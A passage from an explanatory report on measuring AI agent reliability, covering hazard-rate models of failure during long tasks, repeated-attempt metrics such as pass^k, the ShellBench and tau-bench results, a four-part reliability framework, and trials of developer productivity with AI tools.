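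METR's staff may be more demanding about evaluations than most people who would use them. With only a few such projects in a test, one unusual project can dominate the result. If every model fails, the test cannot show which model is closest to succeeding. Experts could make the test more informative by ranking the failed designs, or by estimating how many hours of their own work each would need before they could use it.

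## Does the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on?

A time horizon measures how often an agent completes tasks of a given length, but not when during a task it fails. An agent that completes half of its 12-hour tasks might make its fatal errors mostly near the start, mostly near the end, or evenly throughout. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines last, uses a hazard rate to distinguish these patterns. For an agent, the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far.

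The hazard rate affects what a 50% result implies about higher reliability. An importer who needs correct books 99% of the time, for example, has to estimate from the 50% horizon how short a task must be. The hazard rate is also evidence about why long tasks fail. It should rise during a task if early mistakes lead to more mistakes, and fall if an agent rarely goes wrong once it has understood the task.

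The answer would also change how people use agents. Suppose an agent completes a two-hour task half the time, and the importer can split it into two one-hour parts, each of which the agent starts afresh. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent still completes both parts 50% of the time. If the hazard rate grows in proportion to the time elapsed, splitting the task raises the success rate to 71%. If the hazard rate falls as steeply as some estimates below suggest, splitting lowers the success rate to 40%.

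### A half-life for agents

The simplest possibility is a constant hazard rate. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then halves over each additional stretch of a fixed length, like the radioactivity of a decaying sample, and METR's 50% horizon is its half-life. If T is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is

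S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T).

In the p^n model, with task length measured in minutes of human time instead of steps, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many necessary parts and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

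The model converts a 50% horizon into a horizon for any other success rate p:

T × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. The table shows his conversions, what they imply for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, and how many years later each horizon would reach a given length if horizons doubled every seven months.

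| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | For a 12-hour horizon | Delay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes | 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute | 6 years |

At METR's more recent doubling time of 89 days, the last two delays would shrink to about 1.5 and 2.3 years.

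Ord did not claim that the hazard rate was exactly constant. His curve fitted some models better than METR's curve did and others worse, and he preferred it mainly because it was simpler. It did not fit the human results. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

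### Estimates of a falling risk

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change over time. It adds a shape parameter, k (unrelated to the k in pass^k), to Ord's formula:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k).

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model.

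In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate because these fits gave a k significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Most values of k were around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, while the value for people was about 0.37. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9.

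The shape parameter matters a great deal away from the 50% horizon. In each row of the table, the agent completes exactly half of its 12-hour tasks:

| Shape k | 99% horizon | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 48-hour tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 94% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 37 seconds | 86% | 20% |
| 0.37 | half a second | 76% | 31% |

A lower k means more successes on very long tasks and more failures on short ones, so it is neither better nor worse overall. If people really have a lower k than AI agents, a person and an agent with the same 50% horizon would differ most on the longest projects, where the person would do better.

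The human figure is doubtful, though. METR notes that the professionals it timed often failed for irrelevant reasons. Ord also pointed out in 2025 that a group of people with different abilities could produce such a curve even if each had a constant hazard rate.

Measurement problems may also explain some of the apparent fall in AI agents' hazard rates. The failures on very easy tasks described in the previous section and errors in the human completion times both flatten METR's curves. A flatter curve gives a lower k, regardless of how the hazard rate changes during a task.

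The data don't show whether METR's logistic curve or the Weibull curve is the better choice. Hamilton's fits slightly favoured the logistic, and the two did about equally well when METR compared how accurately several curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

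### When easy and hard tasks are mixed

A falling curve can also appear when the hazard rate is constant in every task. Ord raised this objection in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half a half-life of 4 hours. An evaluator who can't tell the two kinds apart sees only the last column:

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
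|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half-life | 15 minutes | 4 hours | – |
| Survive the first hour | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| Survive both hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| Survive the second hour after surviving the first | 6% | 84% | 79% |

The overall chance of failing falls from 55% in the first hour to 21% in the second, although it doesn't fall for any individual task. The overall chance falls because most runs on hard tasks fail in the first hour, and 93% of the runs that remain are on easy tasks.

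This mixture has a 50% horizon of about 45 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.22, lower than the 0.25 that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A ratio below 0.32 is therefore weak evidence that the hazard rate falls within a task.

Whatever produces the overall curve, it gives the right success rates for tasks picked at random. The explanation matters when someone changes the tasks. If the hazard rate really falls during a task, splitting a long task into separate parts makes failure more likely. If the rate only appears to fall because easy and hard tasks are mixed, splitting makes no difference, but learning to recognize the hard ones would help a lot. In the example, the 99% horizon is about 3.5 minutes for easy tasks and 13 seconds for hard ones.

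METR's tasks do vary in this way. When an agent attempts the same task several times, it usually succeeds every time or fails every time. Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern in 83% of these sets of attempts, compared with about 60% if every attempt were independent and only a task's length mattered. Jonas Moss's critique, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), also finds that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty for AI. In the discussion of that critique, a statistician who works with METR said that some of the spread probably comes from tasks whose human completion times are only estimates.

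The mix of tasks can also change with task length. In a test of 19 tasks in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), agents did better on long tasks than on medium-length ones. The long group included tasks from one field that agents could manage even though a person was expected to need a long time. Readers are unlikely to conclude from this that the agents' work improved after the first hour, but a smaller effect of the same kind would be hard to notice.

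### What a second attempt adds

Zhao proves that a curve of success rates against task length cannot settle the question, however accurately someone measures it. If METR's logistic curve has a slope of β, then any within-task k of at least β can produce exactly that curve, given a suitable mix of task difficulties. Claude Opus 4.6's curve has a slope of about 0.6, so it fits a falling hazard rate with k = 0.6, a constant one with k = 1 or a rising one with k = 2. The same is true of a Weibull curve, so Hamilton's estimates are only lower bounds on the true k. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard rate but difficulty varied between tasks, and a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53.

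Repeated attempts at the same task can separate the explanations, under certain assumptions. Let Z be the difficulty of a particular task, so that one attempt succeeds with probability e^(−Zt^k). If two attempts are independent, both succeed with probability

e^(−2Zt^k) = e^(−Z(2^(1/k) × t)^k).

Two successes at length t are therefore as likely as one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. This holds for every difficulty, and so for any mixture of difficulties that is the same at all lengths.

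If the hazard rate is constant, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. With k = 2, the equivalent single task is 1 hour 25 minutes long, and with k = 0.5, it is four hours long. An evaluator can find the equivalent length by comparing the curve for single successes with the curve for double successes, then solve for k.

In the mixture above, the agent completes 45% of one-hour tasks on a single attempt. It succeeds twice in a row on 0.4% of the hard tasks and 71% of the easy ones, an average of 36%. That matches its success rate on two-hour tasks, so the method gives the correct answer, a constant hazard rate. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard and the hazard rate fell, the single-attempt results would be the same, but the agent would succeed twice in a row on only 20% of one-hour tasks (0.45²).

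### The two METR releases

Zhao applied the method to the individual attempts in both of METR's public data releases. Time Horizon 1.0 contains about 41,600 attempts and Time Horizon 1.1 about 24,000. The releases share most tasks and some attempts, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

None of the main analyses found a falling hazard rate, since no model's 95% interval for k was entirely below 1. The rate could still be falling, because many of the intervals are wide, but this result removes much of the support for Ord's revised view.

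Some of the analyses suggest that the hazard rate rises. The table shows how many leading models, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, had an interval for k entirely above 1:

| Attempts or tasks included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pairs of attempts | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
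| Tasks with estimated human times | Too few data | 0 of 6 |

For Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer release, the estimate using all pairs implies that succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a task of 1 hour 27 minutes. The interval runs from 1 hour 13 minutes to 1 hour 54 minutes, and its upper end is just below the two hours that a constant hazard rate would give. When Zhao used only attempts from different batches, the interval included two hours.

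The second row matters because attempts that run at the same time may share a fault, such as a server outage. They then tend to succeed or fail together, which can make the method falsely indicate a rising hazard rate. Comparing attempts from different batches removes the effect of a fault confined to one batch, but not of one that persists across batches.

The third row is the most serious problem for the finding. In the newer release, the effect disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. This is partly because smaller samples produce wider intervals, but the estimates themselves also moved. The median across eligible models corresponds to a k of about 1.5 for all tasks, 1.3 for tasks with measured times and 1.0 for tasks with estimated times, although the last group contains fewer models.

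Each group of tasks looks closer to a constant hazard rate on its own than the two groups do together, which is odd. This may be because the mix changes with task length. METR estimated the human times for most of its longest tasks, while many shorter ones have measured times, and the method can go wrong when the kind of task changes with length. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible explanations but has not established either.

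The work is also a single-author preprint. The author discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. The paper analyzes many models in many ways without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the intervals may lie above 1 by chance. The mathematical argument against inferring a falling hazard rate from a single-run curve is easier to check and doesn't depend on any of these results.

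### Is a long task a short task continued?

Even a reliable estimate of k above 1 would not show that agents become more error-prone as they work. METR's four-hour tasks are different tasks from its two-hour ones, so to interpret k as describing how the risk of failure changes during a task, Zhao has to assume that a two-hour task behaves like the first half of a four-hour one.

That may be false. Designing a database takes longer than fixing a typo, but it is also a different kind of work. If difficulty for an AI system grows faster than human time, k will exceed 1 even if the hazard rate is constant within every task. METR's data fit both explanations equally well.

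Experiments that vary the length of one kind of task provide better evidence. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four families of artificial tasks at several lengths, over 10,664 attempts. A constant hazard rate fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task family. In the rest, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply, which suggests a rising hazard rate.

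One of the tasks required an agent to follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four links, 87% of the time on eight and 13% on sixteen. If the risk of failure at each link were constant, 87% at eight links would imply about 75% at sixteen. The success rates are consistent with only 15 attempts at each length, but even with so few, the gap between 75% and 13% is too large to plausibly be chance.

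Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard rate. The drop doesn't show that, because the average includes steps after the first error and agents rarely recovered. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of making its first error at each step, and gets every later step wrong after that error. Its chance of being right at step 16 would be only 44%, even with a constant hazard rate. The study's projections for well-known benchmarks are also unreliable. They put success over eight steps at 42% based on a per-step reliability of 61%, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

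*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, described earlier, provides stronger evidence against a constant error rate, because accuracy dropped steeply in all 19 combinations of model and task. But this doesn't prove that a model's error rate rises during a run. In a task such as replacing each letter in a string, the model sees the whole string at the start, and a longer string might make it less accurate from the first letter onward.

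Scoring each step separately avoids that problem. When Sinha and colleagues did this in the running-total task described earlier, they found that the error rate rose from turn to turn. In Serval's ledger task, errors in recognizing repeated records became more common after step 200, while errors in processing the current record showed no clear increase. Later steps included repeats of much older records, so some of the increase came from the steps getting harder rather than the model becoming less reliable. Both tasks are small and artificial, but together the results make a rising hazard rate for repetitive work more plausible than it seemed from the METR curves.

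### The same task at several lengths

An evaluator would have to run the same task at several lengths, with repeated attempts at each, to learn whether the risk of failure rises or falls during realistic work. Zhao proposes tasks in which each shorter version is the beginning of the next longer one.

An evaluator could run such an experiment on bookkeeping, using a ledger of 200 invoices and stopping some runs after 50, some after 100 and some at the end. The invoices should arrive one at a time, so that the agent doesn't know how long the run will be, and in a random order, so that the later ones aren't harder. Repeating the experiment with ledgers from other companies would show whether the result depends on the company.

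Suppose the agent gets the first 50 invoices entirely right in 70% of its attempts at one ledger. With a constant hazard rate, it would get the first 100 entirely right in 49% of attempts (0.7²). With k = 0.6 the figure would be 58%, and with k = 1.9, roughly Zhao's estimate for Opus 4.6, it would be 26%.

The evaluator has to make this comparison for each ledger before averaging. In the earlier mixture, squaring the average one-hour success rate gives 20%, while averaging the squares gives the correct 36%. An evaluator who used the 20% figure would wrongly conclude that the hazard rate falls.

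To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 26% from 49% at the usual 95% confidence level, the experiment would need about 90 attempts at each length. Distinguishing 58% from 49% would take about 600. METR's usual six to eight attempts per task are far too few for any one task, though an evaluator could combine results from many ledgers.

If the hazard rate rises, the evaluator still has to find out why. Zhao suggests planting errors in some runs to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from differences in difficulty and ability to recover. The evaluator could also start some runs at invoice 101 with a correct ledger and an empty history, and compare them with uninterrupted runs with no mistakes by that point. If the fresh runs did better on the second half, the long history would be raising the risk, and the importer could reduce it by restarting the agent every hundred invoices.

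## Will a system that succeeds once succeed again?

An average score can't show whether an agent that closes the importer's books correctly for March will do so again in April. Unlike a programmer with a bad draft, a customer-service agent that has refunded the wrong order can't simply discard the attempt. For such work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

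### The same customer eight times

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and a language model plays the customer in each. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of the two, she wants whichever saves her more money. Under the shop's rules, her instructions lead to exactly one correct outcome. A program compares the shop's final database with that outcome and checks that the agent told her the amounts she asked for.

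Every attempt at a task starts from the same database and instructions, but the customer may phrase her requests differently and the agent may respond differently. GPT-4o, now long out of date, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) was only about 25%. The same average is compatible with very different values of pass^8. It would have been about 2% (0.61^8) if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always completed 61% of the tasks and always failed the rest.

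To estimate pass^k for a task, Yao and colleagues run it n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds six times in eight, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. Cubing the observed success rate of 75% would give 42%. Cubing overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

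Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that the formula assumes earlier attempts don't affect later ones. An evaluator can restore a test database after each attempt, but the importer can't do the same with a bank account. Once Harlow Supplies has been paid, a second attempt is a different task from the first.

*StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for structural engineering, runs each task three times but leaves out pass@3 on the grounds that it would measure a retry policy rather than reliability. It also counts a required result as a failure if the run timed out or the file is missing. If such results were excluded, an agent that crashed on its hardest tasks could look more reliable.

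### One hundred everyday errands

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) measured repeated success on a much larger scale in *ShellBench*. They grouped about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share, and developers built 100 tasks from the common groups. The agent works with a realistically messy collection of emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages, some of them out of date. The median task has 188 files.

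The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task at each level. One model didn't run in one harness, which left 59 model-harness pairings and 53,100 runs. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. An LLM judge grades 90 of the 100 tasks against 340 criteria for correctness and 381 for safety, such as not revealing a private calendar entry in an email. Code grades the other ten.

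Averaged over all 59 pairings, agents passed 44.4% of single attempts. They passed at least one attempt in three 61.2% of the time and all three 28.2% of the time. The last column of this table shows how often each model would pass all three if every task were equally hard for it:

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | All three, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24% |
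| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 23% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 0.7% |

Muse Wonder Full and Opus 5.5 have nearly the same average, but Opus 5.5 more often succeeds three times in a row. With only 100 tasks, a difference of 3.4 points could be due to chance, and so could the order of the top three models.

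Among the models that ran in every harness, model choice accounted for 95.7% of the variation in average scores and harness choice for less than 0.4%. The harness still mattered for some models. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2% of attempts in Claude Code and between 62% and 65% in each of the other four harnesses.

GPT-6 Astra passed at least one attempt in three 75.1% of the time. Together with the other two figures, this determines how often it succeeded exactly once or exactly twice:

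| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If every task had a 62.5% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 48.8% | 24% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 44% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 26% |
| 0 | 24.9% | 5% |

On about three quarters of tasks, Astra either passed all three attempts or failed all three. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks. They are not completely predictable, though, because its results on the rest varied between attempts.

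### When is it worth trying again?

If every task had a 62.5% chance, a second attempt after a failure would succeed 62.5% of the time. Astra's actual results imply a much lower chance, because a failure is evidence that the task is one of the hard ones. The table combines those results with Koc and colleagues' estimate that an attempt with Astra costs $1.10 in tokens:

| Attempt | Chance of success if all earlier attempts failed | Token cost per extra success |
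|---|---:|---:|
| First | 62.5% | $1.76 |
| Second | 23% | $4.70 |
| Third | 13% | $8.25 |

Retrying also requires someone to notice that the first attempt failed, and an ordinary user has no list of 721 criteria to check it against. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore include failed attempts, recovery and review in the cost of a success. If a person paid $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, the costs in the last column rise to about $10, $26 and $46. After one or two failures, it may be cheaper for that person to do the task themselves.

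Past successes also help predict the next result. Once Astra has passed a task, it passes the next attempt 86% of the time, rising to 91% after two passes. An importer who has carefully checked two good runs of a particular job can trust the agent with that job more than its average pass rate alone would justify, but a 9% failure rate is still far too high for unattended payments.

Another idea is to run the agent three times and have a person check only the jobs on which the results disagree. This would catch many occasional errors but could miss jobs on which the agent makes the same mistake every time. If the reviewer saw only the cases where some of Astra's attempts passed and others failed, they would see 26% of the total, and a third of the remaining cases would be failures on all three attempts. In practice, three failed attempts may contain different mistakes, so comparing them could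 reveal some of these failures too, but not if the agent picked Harlow Supplies all three times.

Concentrated failures are at least easier to work around. If the agent always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, the importer can send those to an accountant and let the agent handle the rest.

### The right restaurant and a failed task

ShellBench's pass rates depend heavily on its strict grading. In one task, the user wants to have dinner after work with three friends, and the agent has to find the one restaurant they can all reach, afford and eat at. A saved web page shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms a private event there that evening. Another has a reservation, but at the farther of its two branches.

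Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all the files behind the decision on budget and timing. Those attempts got the same grade as one that recommended a closed restaurant.

The criterion isn't arbitrary, because the user had asked for the names of those files and naming them makes the answer easier to check. But whether an omission should count as a failure depends on the job. Most people choosing a restaurant would still find the incomplete answer useful, while a bookkeeping entry that doesn't identify its supporting documents may be unusable.

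Some of these omissions were systematic. In the Codex harness, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts solely because it didn't name its sources, but this happened in only one of nine attempts in OpenClaw. An agent can therefore make the right decision every time and still fail consistently because of a reporting habit that a clearer instruction might fix.

Koc and colleagues also regraded the attempts without the criteria for naming sources and handling outdated information. Astra's average rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 18.8% to 38.4%. No model moved more than one place in the ranking, but Codex moved from fourth to first among the harnesses, whose averages had been very close.

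Lenient grading would hide more serious faults. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% broke a safety criterion. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, the sort of error the importer fears. Other safety failures are less alarming than they sound. In the tasks intended for public release, the criterion agents failed most often required a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that didn't mention the pickup failed it.

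Requiring an answer to pass every criterion also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of satisfied criteria, independently, a perfect answer to a task with eight criteria fails about 15% of the time. When people checked individual criteria, they confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 failures. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged answers repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. Some of the apparent inconsistency between attempts therefore comes from the judge, so an agent's true rate of three successes in a row may be higher than the published rate.

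The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested, which could have biased its grades. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses tested, though its average was only 0.01 points above the next harness's.

### A horizon for four successes in a row

The same stricter standard can apply to time horizons. *The reliability gap* (Merlet Echavarría, 2026), a preprint that Zhao cites, connects agents' consistency over repeated trials with how long a task they can handle on their own. If four runs must all succeed, for example, METR's usual six or eight attempts per task are enough to estimate a horizon.

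The result depends on how concentrated the failures are in particular tasks. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard and the attempts are independent, an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row when its chance on each attempt is 84% (0.84^4 ≈ 0.5). On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate is 84% for tasks of about 45 minutes. If the agent instead passes each task either every time or never, requiring four successes leaves the horizon at 12 hours.

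The true figure lies somewhere in between. In METR's data, repeated attempts at a task mostly all succeed or all fail, which suggests a horizon well above 45 minutes. An employer still can't tell beforehand whether a new task is one the agent always completes. For that employer, the horizon for four successes is mainly useful for recurring jobs.

### Easy questions in different words

Failures on easy questions are better evidence of inconsistency than failures on hard ones, which may mean that the model lacks the ability. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a benchmark of easy questions in November 2026. It has 544 elementary prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic capabilities. In one, the model must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark is meant to test whether a model answers each question, and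 slight variations of it, correctly every time.

Requiring a right answer every time makes small error rates easier to see. If a question has four variants and a model has an independent 98% chance of answering each correctly, it gets all four right only about 92% of the time. Google reports that leading models made significant progress on the benchmark in the six months before its release.

Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. This will keep the benchmark difficult, but scores on the new questions will be a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because people will have chosen the questions for their difficulty.

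Varying the wording matters because users rarely phrase a request the same way twice. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared rewording a question with repeating it. Four models answered about 400 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, with five answers per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question were more likely to differ in correctness when the wording changed than when it stayed the same.

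On a test of common misconceptions, the small model Qwen3-8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of pairs when the question was worded the same way both times, and in 17.2% when the wording differed. The models tested were older or small, so current ones may be less sensitive to wording. Still, an evaluator who repeats a single prompt can overestimate how reliable a system will be for people who phrase their requests differently. They can also underestimate what the system can do, because another wording might have produced the right answer.

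### Four parts of reliability

An agent can also be unreliable in ways that repeated attempts don't reveal, such as giving no warning that its answer is probably wrong. Rabanser and colleagues draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they measure with twelve scores. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

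| Part | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task under the same conditions | Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, tool faults and changes such as new date formats | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but some were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing | Confidence matched average success better in newer models, but often didn't identify the failures |
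| Safety | An LLM judge looked for broken rules and rated the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench |

Consistency covers how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied a lot. Changes in order are harmless in many jobs but make an agent's work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run.

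Predictability has two components, calibration and discrimination. Suppose an agent gets 180 of 200 invoices right and reports 90% confidence in every one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it matches the actual success rate, but it doesn't help an accountant find the 20 errors. For that, the agent must discriminate, which means reporting lower confidence on the invoices it got wrong. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

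The safety score is

1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation).

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation on 8% of tasks scores 98% on safety, and so does one that commits a serious violation on 2%. The importer would much prefer the first agent if the serious violation is a payment to the wrong company. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too, as in this example, so buyers should look at its two components separately.

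The researchers chose this division into four and acknowledge that others are possible. Their results come from two benchmarks, with one harness each. They also set most models to vary their answers as little as possible, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at settings that give better accuracy.

AI as Normal Technology's early summary of the study, *New Paper*, reported that reliability had improved only modestly over 18 months. Rabanser and colleagues later corrected a mistake in how they had calculated consistency, but the revised study, described earlier, reached much the same conclusion.

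How reliable an agent must be depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can be good enough to help a person but not to work unsupervised. If the importer's accountant approves every entry, a wrong supplier takes a few minutes to correct, provided the accountant notices it. If the agent can send payments by itself, the same error costs the importer the amount of the bill.

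## Do test results hold in real use?

A test would rarely include the accountant who approves the importer's entries. A benchmark typically gives an agent a clear request and a fixed set of files, and nobody corrects the agent's work before it is scored. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses the term "ecological validity" for how closely a test's setting resembles the one where people will use the system.

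The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. It argues that benchmark scores alone don't reliably predict how a system will behave, and that no set of tests can anticipate every failure. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses. But tests can also make a system look worse than it would be in real use.

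### What changes outside the test

| Difference | Example from the importer's business | Usual effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests | "Book these the usual way" | Too favorable if the agent guesses, less so if it can ask |
| Changing data | A supplier changes its bank details during the month | Too favorable |
| Other people | A colleague edits the ledger while the agent is working | Usually too favorable |
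| Long unattended runs | Nobody looks at the ledger for three weeks | Too favorable |
| Cost of errors | A false payment costs far more than a misdated bill | Either, because most scores count both as one failure |
| Users who correct mistakes | The accountant asks why Harlow Supplies has sent a bill | Too harsh |
| Users who miss mistakes | The accountant approves last month's exchange rate | Too favorable if the buyer expects someone to catch errors |

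These differences can offset each other. Users' corrections lower the error rate, just as an agent's own repairs do. Suppose an agent gets 10% of invoices wrong in a test, and unclear requests raise that to 20% in use. If the accountant corrects three quarters of the errors, 5% of the invoices stay wrong, so the test overstated the error rate. If the accountant corrects a quarter, 15% stay wrong, and the test understated it. An evaluator who doesn't know what share of errors users correct can't tell whether the test result is too high or too low. The final error rate also leaves out the time the accountant spends on corrections.

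Benchmarks made from real assignments, and ShellBench's tasks based on real requests, are closer to real use, but their requests and files are still fixed in advance. Results also depend on the technical set-up. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. It recommends testing every set-up a company plans to use, because a model that answers multiple-choice questions safely may behave differently inside an agent's harness.

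### Experienced developers, with and without AI

Randomized trials in real workplaces can measure the effect of users' corrections. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which averaged two hours. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

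Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

This was partly because the developers had to deal with the AI's mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. On tasks where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A benchmark would score the same suggestions without counting that time.

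The trial measured time, so it provides little evidence about errors that nobody noticed. The recorded time includes corrections made after a colleague's review, but an error that both the developer and the reviewer missed added nothing to it. Becker and colleagues found the quality of the work similar with and without AI, but they didn't search the finished code for hidden faults. The developers' false impression of their own speed is more informative. If experienced people can misjudge something as easy to time as their own work, their satisfaction with an AI tool is weak evidence that its output is correct.

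The tools in that trial are now old. In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers came from the first trial:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
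| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants withheld tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. METR thinks AI now speeds up these developers, but it can't tell from the trial by how much.

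The follow-up is even less informative about hidden errors. Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. The trial may therefore have compared the time needed to produce work of different quality.

### A company that doubled its output

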